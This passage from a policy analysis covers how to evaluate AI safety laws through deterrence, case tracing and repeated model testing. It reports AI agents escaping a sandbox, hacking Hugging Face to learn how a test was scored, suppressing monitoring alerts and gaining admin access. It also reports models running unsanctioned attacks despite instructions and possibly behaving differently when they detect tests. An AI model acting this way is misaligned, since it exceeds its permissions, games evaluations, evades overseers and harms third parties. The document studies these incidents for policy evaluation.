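The fine may be the smallest part of what a company loses when it is caught. Victims can sue, and courts can order changes. Customers may also leave, though the Home Depot study could not establish whether they do. SB 53 gives outsiders no right to sue over violations of the law and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But a report the law requires could alert people who can sue on other grounds.

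That creates a problem for reporting duties. Suppose a developer discovers a reportable incident, and disclosing it would cost $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. If it hides the incident and has a 10% chance of being found out, its expected cost under SB 53 is only:

0.10 × ($20 million + $1 million) = $2.1 million

Disclosure would be cheaper only if the fine for hiding the incident exceeded $180 million. If protected whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough. The model leaves out managers' honesty and any personal risk they run, both of which favor disclosure.

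### Enforcement up to December 2026

California appears to have imposed no penalty under SB 53 in the law's first year. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026 and seems not to have used it yet.

California's main action so far rests on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. A penalty could deter that choice but not the breakout itself, which nobody at OpenAI decided on.

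Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In Becker's terms, giving up those profits would remove the gain, which could matter far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

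The suit also shows that detection is uncertain. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, so a developer may not always know what there is to report.

### Certainty and severity

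In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from his reviews of research on crime that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In the simple model, by contrast, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size.

He singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In a randomized trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years or more in prison, had a moderate effect. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent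 effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age at which they are tried as adults found no convincing fall in offending, though young men in one of them thought jail had become 5.2 percentage points more likely.

Nagin infers that lengthening an already long prison sentence deters little additional crime, while a modest penalty can deter if it is nearly certain. The penalty still has to hurt, which is a reason to doubt that SB 53's fine would deter violations on its own.

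Part of his explanation is that being caught has its own costs, such as lost standing, whatever the sentence. With invented figures for a company, suppose a 10% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine and $50 million in other losses:

| | Expected cost of a breach |
|---|---|
| As above | $5.1 million |
| Fine doubled to $2 million | $5.2 million |
| Chance of being caught doubled to 20% | $10.2 million |

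The chance of a penalty is the product of several probabilities. If the state detects half of all breaches, acts on 40% of those and wins half its cases, the chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 probably failed at the first step, detection.

Nagin's evidence comes from individuals, many of them young or with criminal records. A company whose lawyers can calculate its legal exposure may respond more to the severity of penalties than these individuals do. His conclusion is therefore a reason to test the effects of certainty and severity separately for AI developers, but it cannot replace that test.

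### Why the death-penalty studies settled nothing

Researchers have spent decades trying to measure whether executions deter murder. Some studies found that executions save many lives, others that they increase homicides, and others that they have no effect. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a US National Research Council review of the research done since the Supreme Court allowed executions to resume in 1976, concludes that the studies can't show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or doesn't affect the homicide rate, and that nobody should use them to decide policy. An earlier council committee reached much the same conclusion in 1978.

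One flaw was that none of the studies accounted for the long prison sentence a murderer would otherwise receive. The useful comparison is between execution and that sentence, and states with the death penalty may also have harsher prison terms, which could themselves deter murder. An evaluator of SB 53 likewise has to separate fear of its penalty from fear of suits under older laws.

The studies also had no good account of what potential murderers believe about their risk of execution. Many assumed that people respond to the true risk, but even researchers can't agree on how to calculate it. Only 15% of people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed, and courts had reversed many of the sentences. The results depended heavily on which measure of risk was used, and there was no evidence that one measure was better than another. For AI laws, an evaluator could divide penalties by known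 breaches, by reported incidents or by the number of developers, and get three different risks. It would be more useful to ask compliance staff every year how likely they think a penalty is.

Finally, the researchers relied on assumptions that nobody could check, for instance that states had adopted their penalties as if at random. The committee recommended weaker, more credible assumptions, even if these produce only a range of possible effects. It also warned against treating a failure to find deterrence as proof that there is none. It did not review research on other punishments, so its conclusions don't extend to fines.

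### Randomly chosen workplace inspections

Inspections are easier to study because a regulator can choose whom to inspect by lottery. California's workplace-safety agency did this in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards and 26% lower injury costs. Employment was 2.7% higher, with a 95% interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The interval for sales was much wider, from −8.4% to 8.8%.

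The researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries, rather than companies' own injury logs, because inspectors often make companies keep better logs. Levine told a congressional subcommittee that injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. An evaluator using the logs could have concluded that enforcement increased injuries.

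The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed the paper and rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list the agency used for its lottery, so they had to construct the comparison group themselves.

A larger study of federal inspections used lists of the workplaces chosen for inspection. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, and the researchers registered their analysis. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the study, reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so the effect on the inspected workplaces was about 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

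*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published paper, gives a much larger estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. Some of the gap arises because inspectors later visited many workplaces that were not chosen in the lottery. After four years, they had inspected 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, according to the paper's online appendix. Dividing the 3% estimate by that 50-point difference gives an effect of roughly 6% per inspection. The longer period and other changes in the analysis presumably account for the rest of the gap. The 3% estimate deserves more weight as a test because it follows the analysis plan.

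These studies show that inspections probably prevent injuries, but they don't show that the threat of inspection does. Workplaces in both groups faced the threat, so comparing them doesn't measure its effect. The inspected companies may also have improved because an inspector pointed out a hazard, rather than out of fear.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, looked for effects on workplaces that inspectors had not visited. One inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries by 2.2% at the company's other sites, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. Fear of a repeat citation could explain this, because regulators could issue one if another of the company's sites had broken the same rule within three years, but so could a memo from head office about the hazard. The study found no detectable effect on neighboring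 companies, which may never have heard about the inspection. Publicity might change that, because earlier work by Johnson, which the paper cites, found that press releases about penalties improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry.

### Separating fear from other causes

To test deterrence, a state would have to vary the threat of inspection. In the sandbox example, it could assign each sandbox by lottery to a 50% or a 5% chance of inspection this year, and tell developers the result. If developers tighten security more in the 50% group in the weeks before any inspector arrives, advice from inspectors can't be the reason. The evaluator should count break-outs in both groups, since developers might move staff from the 5% group to the 50% group.

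| Observation | What deterrence predicts | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced chance of inspection | More precautions where the chance is higher, before any visit | Developers moved staff from other sandboxes |
| Size of the penalty | More change where the fine is a larger share of revenue | Smaller companies had more room to improve |
| A penalty for another company | Uninspected developers tighten their controls soon afterwards | The news taught them about a flaw |
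| Legal thresholds | Companies cluster just below the line | They are avoiding paperwork, not fines |

SB 53 offers a small natural test of whether penalties lead developers to report incidents. All frontier developers must report critical incidents, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large ones. If both groups report equally well, the penalty probably isn't why they report. There may be very few small frontier developers, which would weaken the test.

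If developers cluster just below SB 53's computing threshold, that would spoil a comparison across the threshold, but it would be good evidence that companies want to avoid the law. It would not show that the law makes anyone safer, because a developer that stops just short of the threshold may have built an almost equally capable model with fewer legal duties.

Timing alone can't show that deterrence caused a company to add safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after an attack that was embarrassing, informative and likely to bring lawsuits, and one company's history can't show which of these prompted the change. A plan written before anyone knows the date of the first fine under SB 53 could list precautions to watch at several developers and predict which ones will change after the fine.

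### Deterrence between states

Governments can't fine one another, so deterrence between them relies on threats. The best-known proposal for AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which a state that bids aggressively for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

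The sabotage would escalate in steps. Rivals would start with spying, then covertly disrupt the model's training, then openly attack data centers with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them if necessary. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position. They recommend making the situation more stable by clarifying the steps in advance and building data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

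Unlike a fine, sabotage takes away the prize. If *s* is the chance that rivals detect and stop the project in time, the bid pays when:

(1 − *s*) × value of success > cost of the project + *s* × damage from sabotage

With invented values of 100 for a successful bid, 10 for its cost and 20 for the damage from sabotage, the bid stops being worthwhile once *s* exceeds 75%. If a successful bid is worth 1,000 instead, *s* has to exceed 97%. A government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance would therefore be very hard to deter unless sabotage were almost certain to succeed or could do far more damage.

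Critics mostly doubt that *s* is that high. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford argues that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas nobody has defined what counts as a bid for AI dominance. He adds that rivals may not see a bid in time and that sabotage may only delay it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are imperfect signs of progress, so a state could miss a real bid or attack a harmless project. A RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), questions the nuclear analogy because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike first and risk starting a war.

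Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence is imperfect but better than the alternatives. That may be true, but deterrence could be the best option and still fail. The disagreement over visibility is easier to test. Governments could run exercises in which one team hides a large training project and another tries to find it within a fixed time, using only the intelligence it would have in practice. If the searchers usually failed, that would support the critics' doubts about detection.

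Supporters could also commit in advance to public signs that deterrence is working. For example, they could predict that by the end of 2028 the US and China will each have stated which AI projects they would act against, and that neither will have openly started a project on the other's list. If one country did so, and the other knew and took no action for a year, that would count heavily against the threat's credibility. Vague statements should not satisfy the prediction, because observers couldn't tell which projects they covered.

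The absence of an attack proves little about whether deterrence works. The threat may have worked, but it is equally possible that no government tried for dominance, or that one did and its rivals failed to notice. An attack may also have happened without the public knowing, because covert sabotage is meant to look like an ordinary technical failure. The absence of a race is just as ambiguous. A government might hold back because the technology is too expensive, too unreliable or too dangerous to its own citizens.

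Internal records in which officials said they canceled a project because they expected sabotage would be much stronger evidence of deterrence than years in which nothing happened. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades, so an evaluator would probably see them too late to help with any decision about AI.

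## Judging whether a rule would have prevented a particular incident

After a serious incident, supporters of a rule say it would have prevented the incident, and opponents say it would have made no difference. An evaluator can check both claims against the wording of the rule and the record of what happened, but can't settle the dispute with statistics because a single case has no comparison group.

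### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards because the models were supposed to be isolated in a sandbox. Hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It judged that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

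The activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and ended on July 13. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

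California's lawsuit of November 16 alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 by the time of the suit. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that some agents allegedly gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. The state is seeking court-ordered changes and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. Because the suit rests on older law, even a victory for the state wouldn't show which AI law would have prevented the breach.

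### Three claims about the law

The most common claim is that SB 53 did not cover the breach. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell short of the law's reporting threshold. The breach injured nobody and caused less damage than the law requires, so only the provision on models that deceive their developers could still apply.

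That provision is harder to rule out. It exempts tests designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption might not apply. The state's reading is reasonable, but a lawyer could argue for another.

Besides its reporting duty, SB 53 requires a large developer to write and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including models that circumvent oversight. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside both the disclosure and the enforcement rules. Whether it fell outside the enforcement rules depends on what OpenAI committed to in its framework and whether the company did it.

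Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, makes the second claim. He told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that choosing the narrower law after the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake. The final text of SB 1047 was broader on reporting, giving developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. But another central duty, to assess a model's dangers and add safeguards before using it, did not apply to use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". The July breach happened during an evaluation, so to show that this duty applied, Wiener's supporters would have to argue that testing hacking skills in an insecure sandbox was not reasonable.

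OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, made the third claim in August, when it asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. SB 53 already applies to unreleased models, since incident reports have to state whether a model was in internal use, although news coverage described the proposal as extending the law to them. The proposal would add the duty to monitor and lower the threshold for harm.

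Readers could easily take these claims to mean that a different law would have prevented the breach, although none of them is explicitly about prevention. A law can cover an incident without preventing it. For example, if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the July attack, the report would have arrived after the damage was done.

### Four steps

To judge whether a rule would have prevented an incident, an evaluator can work through four steps:

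1. Reconstruct the chain of events that led to the harm, with dates.
2. Find the duty in the rule that would have applied at some point in that chain.
3. Ask whether compliance with that duty would have broken the chain.
4. Ask whether the company would have complied.

The chain in July ran roughly as follows:

test with reduced safeguards → weak isolation → agents get out → nobody stops them → attack on Hugging Face

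The table applies the second and third steps to this chain.

| Duty | Would it have applied? | Would compliance have broken the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: report critical incidents | No, on the state's reading | No, because the report comes afterwards |
| SB 1047: be able to shut the model down promptly | Probably | Only if OpenAI had noticed during the attack |
| SB 1047: report earlier escapes within 72 hours | Only if they had raised the risk of a critical harm | Possibly, if someone had acted on the reports |
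| SB 1047: annual outside audit | From January 2026 | Possibly, if the auditor had examined the sandbox before July and OpenAI had fixed the flaw |
| OpenAI's proposal: monitor models under test | Yes | Possibly, if an alert had led someone to stop the agents |

The last step needs evidence about the company, such as whether it kept similar promises before the incident. Its conduct afterwards is weaker evidence of compliance, but can help with the third step. OpenAI strengthened its security after July. According to the state's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, another agent still left its sandbox on September 20 and reached an outside chatbot. If that is true, a sincere effort to comply with a duty to secure sandboxes might not have been enough in July either.

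### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to judge the causes of single events such as wars and revolutions. They consider how likely each piece of evidence would be if a claim were true and how likely if it were false. Two kinds of test are especially useful. A claim that fails a hoop test is rejected, though passing is only weak support for it. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a claim, and failing one weakens it only slightly.

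With invented probabilities, and starting from 50% confidence in the claim, Bayes' rule gives:

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | If it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

The claim that the July breach would not have happened if Newsom had signed SB 1047 is stronger than what Wiener is reported to have said. Each duty in the bill needs its own test.

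SB 1047's shutdown duty could have stopped the attack only if OpenAI had known about it while it was happening. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only a week after it ended, so the duty fails the hoop test on present evidence. Shutdown would have been more relevant on September 20. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. Even then, OpenAI seems to have been able to stop the run but slow to decide to do so.

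Audits are a better candidate. The hoop test is whether an auditor would have examined the sandbox before July. We can't tell, because SB 1047's annual audits were to begin in January 2026 and a developer might have scheduled its first for the autumn. A smoking gun would be an email from the spring of 2026 in which an OpenAI engineer proposed closing the hole and a manager refused because no law or auditor required it. Such an email might turn up in the lawsuit. Its absence would count only slightly against the claim, because managers seldom write such things down.

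Earlier reports might also have helped. Bonta alleges, according to CBS News, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of agents escaping before the attack. But someone has to notice an escape to report it, so missed signs would never have reached the state.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach, though audits might have. Senator Scott Wiener can still be right that the narrower law was a mistake, because preventing this one attack isn't the only reason to prefer a stronger law. The breach also doesn't show that SB 53 failed at its stated purpose. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office in 2025, presented the bill as a transparency requirement.

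### A study of 480 incidents

One case can't show how often a rule would help, so some researchers have tried to judge many cases by the same method. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database. They removed incidents before 2020, malicious misuse, scams and other cases they considered irrelevant, which left 480. They then used automated text analysis to look for signs of compliance with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risks.

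Mumtaz and colleagues found that internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant with the AI Act's duty to monitor systems after sale, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. They call this a 17-fold difference and suggest that monitoring may be the most effective step available.

The sample of incidents is biased because companies often find and fix problems internally, and those incidents never reach a public database. Companies with good monitoring may also be better run in other ways.

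A more basic problem is that the coding scheme uses how an incident was detected as evidence of compliance with the monitoring duty. A company whose own monitoring found the problem was necessarily monitoring something, so much of the 17-fold gap follows from the definitions. Under the voluntary US framework, which covers much more than monitoring, the gap was only 1.65-fold (95.8% against 58.1%).

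The study also can't show that monitoring prevents harm, because it includes only incidents that happened, and any that monitoring prevented wouldn't be in the database. The label "non-compliant" is also misleading, since the EU has postponed its monitoring duty for high-risk systems until December 2027. In most cases the label means only that press reports didn't mention monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues leave checking the automated codes against expert judgment to future research.

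### GPS-Bench and official inquiries

The second attempt tried to use expert judgment as a standard. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 1,233 laws and other AI policy documents. The benchmark scores how well language models predict whether a proposal passes, whom it affects, and whether it helps or hurts them. It doesn't score whether a rule prevents incidents, but an appendix describes an earlier system that diagnoses why rules fail.

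That system rates a measure on six factors and multiplies the scores:

closure = relevance × coverage × verification × enforcement × timeliness × containment

The bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would help most. Suppose SB 1047's shutdown duty scored 0.9 on every factor except timeliness, where it scored 0.05 because OpenAI noticed too late. The product of the scores would be 0.03. Raising timeliness to 0.9 would raise the product to 0.53, so earlier detection would help far more than larger fines. Le and colleagues warn that the product is not a probability and is useful only for comparing weaknesses.

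Researchers coded 57 cases from AI and older fields such as nuclear power and finance, then asked a language model to try to refute each of the five links in every causal chain. No chain survived intact. When they gave the model reasons for each link, 27 chains did. A causal chain can thus look convincing as a story even when few of its links can withstand a skeptic who hasn't heard the reasons for them.

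Official inquiries had named the link that failed in each of 11 past incidents. A model given a neutral summary of the facts, without the inquiry's conclusion, picked the same link in eight of them. The researchers had coded eight of the incidents themselves and agreed with the inquiry in four. They disagreed on the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, where the inquiry stressed weak enforcement and the researchers had blamed a lack of backup capacity.

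Le and colleagues conclude that the model's codes matched the inquiries' findings more often than their own did. But three of the model's eight matches were on cases the researchers hadn't coded. On the eight cases both had coded, the model matched five findings and the researchers four. The model may also have reproduced findings about famous disasters from its training data. With so few cases, the researchers' true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 78%. The result is still a useful warning, because the researchers had designed a coding scheme and studied the cases closely, yet disagreed with the official finding half the time.

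### Hindsight and favorable cases

Inquiries are prone to hindsight bias because their members know how the incident ended. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them the outcome, and they thought it had been more likely from the start than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

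Bonta's statement that the breach was "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" may reflect hindsight bias. CBS News also reports that he said OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings show that OpenAI expected attacks of this general kind, but not that it could have predicted this one. Stronger evidence would be a warning about this sandbox dated before the breach, together with a count of similar warnings that no breach followed. If engineers had flagged 200 possible weaknesses that spring, the one that led to the breach would have been much harder to identify in June than in August.

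Hindsight can also produce rules that fit only the last incident. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty closely describes the July attack, but it might not cover the September escape to an outside chatbot if the agent exposed nobody's confidential information. OpenAI's separate request for stronger internal security might cover the escape.

People can also choose cases that suit them. If a rule would have prevented 5 of the 80 losses of control, a supporter can describe those five and an opponent five of the other 75, both accurately. Sampling from the 27 incidents OpenAI had made public wouldn't solve this, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish. A study of incidents also doesn't count the harmless tests the same rule would have delayed.

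### Choosing the cases before they happen

An evaluator can reduce both problems by registering the rules for choosing and coding incidents before the incidents occur. For the sandbox inspections, the plan could include every break-out over the next two years that appears in developers' reports or victims' records, or a random sample of 40 if there are more than that. It would also specify the exact wording of the duties to be judged and what evidence a coder needs before answering "would have prevented it".

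Someone other than the coders should write each case file and end it just before the break-out. The set should include test runs that ended safely, to check whether the coders can tell which runs will end in a break-out. If they can't, they shouldn't call the break-outs foreseeable. The files should also omit company names. Le and colleagues' protocol removes identifying names and wording that reveals the outcome, and it stores dated predictions before anyone looks at the results. By early January 2027 they can start scoring 68 pending predictions, though these concern whether proposals become law, not whether they work.

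The plan can also include a decoy, a duty that couldn't plausibly prevent a break-out. Suppose two coders agree that inspections would have prevented 12 of 40 break-outs, and that a duty to publish the developer's electricity use would have prevented four. The second figure should be zero, so the coders are too generous and 12 is probably too high.

California's November recommendations already contain duties that can be tested this way. According to CalMatters, they include independent testing and a requirement to show that a model can be shut down in an emergency. If an evaluator registers draft wording for these duties now, coders can apply it to every break-out of 2027, including those that neither supporters nor opponents would have chosen as examples.

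## Testing claims about rare catastrophes

An evaluator who registers a plan to study break-outs can expect to observe enough of them within a few years. But many supporters of strict AI rules worry more about catastrophes that might happen once a century or have never happened, and nobody can collect a sample of those.

### Why waiting doesn't work

Suppose serious AI incidents happen twice a year on average and a regime halves that rate. An evaluator counts incidents for *T* years before the regime starts and *T* years after. The expected counts are 2*T* and *T*, so the expected difference is *T*. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate in each period, the variance of each count equals its expected value, so the variance of the difference is 2*T* + *T* = 3*T*.

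The evaluator uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for a fall. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the expected difference has to be 2.487 standard deviations (1.645 for the test plus 0.842 for the power):

*T* ÷ √(3*T*) = 2.487

*T* = 3 × 2.487² ≈ 18½ years

The study would therefore take 37 years in total. For a catastrophe that happens once a century, the expected counts are 0.01*T* and 0.005*T*, and the same calculation gives:

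*T* = 2.487² × 0.015 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 3,700 years

In both cases the test needs about 37 events before the regime and about 19 after it, so it is impractical for catastrophes, because no society would wait for 56 of them to find out whether a law works.

Years without a catastrophe are also very weak evidence that a regime works. If the annual risk is 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. If a regime halves the risk, the chance is 0.995^10, or about 0.95. Ten such years therefore favor the claim that the regime halves the risk over the claim that it has no effect by a factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.05.

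| Quiet years | Probability at 1% annual risk | Probability at 0.5% | Factor in favor of the regime | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 62% |

If a regime is claimed to halve a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, it would take nearly 600 years without a catastrophe before that record was 20 times as likely under the claim as under no effect. A catastrophe in the first decade would be stronger evidence than a decade without one, lowering confidence in the claim from 50% to 34%. It wouldn't refute the claim, because a regime that halves the risk still leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe within ten years.

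### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

Warning signs are more frequent than catastrophes, so evaluators can study them sooner. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. These reports help identify hazards, but they are a poor outcome measure because reporting is voluntary. Flight recorders give evaluators better data because they capture every landing, so an airline can calculate how many approaches per thousand were too fast.

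The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also estimates how close an event at a reactor came to disaster. Its analysts start with the failure that occurred and calculate the probability that the remaining protections would have failed too. Suppose a cooling pump breaks, the backup pump fails one time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore cooling by other means one time in ten. The event then has a one in 10,000 chance of damaging the reactor core. Ten such events in a year add up to a risk of about 0.1%, and an evaluator can track that total over time.

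This calculation is possible because engineers know which barriers a reactor has and have decades of data on how often pumps fail. Nobody has comparable figures for the barriers between an escaped AI model and a catastrophe. Without them, an evaluator can measure only the first term on the right-hand side of this equation:

catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe + catastrophes without a near miss

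Suppose there are 100 break-outs a year, and each has a one in 20,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The annual risk from break-outs is then 0.5%. Another 0.5% comes from routes that involve no break-out, such as a criminal using a model as its developer released it. If the sandbox inspections halve the number of break-outs, an evaluator could detect the drop with less than five months of data from each side of the inspections' start date, but the total annual risk would fall only from 1% to 0.75%.

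Even that figure holds only if the remaining break-outs are no more dangerous than before. If new models double the chance that a break-out becomes a catastrophe, the total risk returns to 1%. The inspections would still have helped, since the risk without them would have been 1.5%. But if they had prevented only harmless break-outs, they would have halved the number of break-outs without making a catastrophe any less likely.

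### Repeated tests of AI models

Anyone with access to a model can run it hundreds of times in a situation designed to elicit unsanctioned actions and record how often it takes them, so an evaluator doesn't have to wait for near misses to happen. If models took unsanctioned actions in 10% of test runs before a rule and 5% after it, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 340 runs for each period.

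The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published two sets of such rates in 2026. The first, in AISI's *Incident Report*, came by accident from a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July. In 10 runs (8%), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations over the internet. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

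In September AISI deliberately tested for similar conduct, this time in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on). OpenAI has also published results from its own test, which gives a model difficult or impossible tasks to see whether it exceeds its authorized scope.

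| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI exercise on the live internet | — | 1 of 35 runs (3%) | — | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| AISI simulation | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% | — |
| OpenAI's scope test | — | 48% | 0% | — |

Sol and Astra rank in opposite orders in the last two rows. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model and cites the scope test in support, while AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. Both results can be correct, because the tests present different situations and count different acts. But if a safety law had taken effect between the two releases, its supporters could have reported that violations fell from 48% to zero, and its opponents could have reported that attacks more than quadrupled. The registered plan therefore has to specify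 the test, its instructions and the model's safeguard settings.

In both of its tests, AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the rates describe what the models attempt without them. A law that made developers improve their filters would not change these rates, so an evaluator of that law should run each model with its filters on. An evaluator could use the rates with filters off for a law about how developers train their models.

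The July runs also weren't independent. One agent left instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted came from a single line of activity by one agent. The usual margins of error, which assume independent runs, would make the 8% look more precise than it is. An evaluator can avoid this dependence by resetting the environment and cutting off communication between runs.

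A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they detect a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September results. Suppose a model attacks in 30% of the runs it takes to be real and in none that it detects as simulations. If it detects 20% of the simulations, the measured rate is 24%. If its successor detects 60% of them, the rate is 12%, and the developer appears to have halved the risk even though the successor is just as dangerous outside the test.

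Tests can also become too easy. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but GPT-6.2 Astra did in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test measures skill at hacking, not willingness to attack without permission, but either kind of score can reach 0% or 100%, after which the test can't register further change in that direction. An evaluator who introduces a harder test should also run it on the old models, so that the two series of scores overlap.

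The median run of AISI's hardest test cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, 340 runs would cost about $57,000, which a state or a large developer could easily afford.

### From a test rate to a catastrophe

A lower rate of attacks in a test doesn't meet the conditions for a valid surrogate unless it reliably predicts less harm. To convert the rate into a risk of catastrophe, an evaluator would have to know:

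- how often models meet a similar temptation in real use, and whether they behave there as they do in the test
- how many attempts succeed against real defenses
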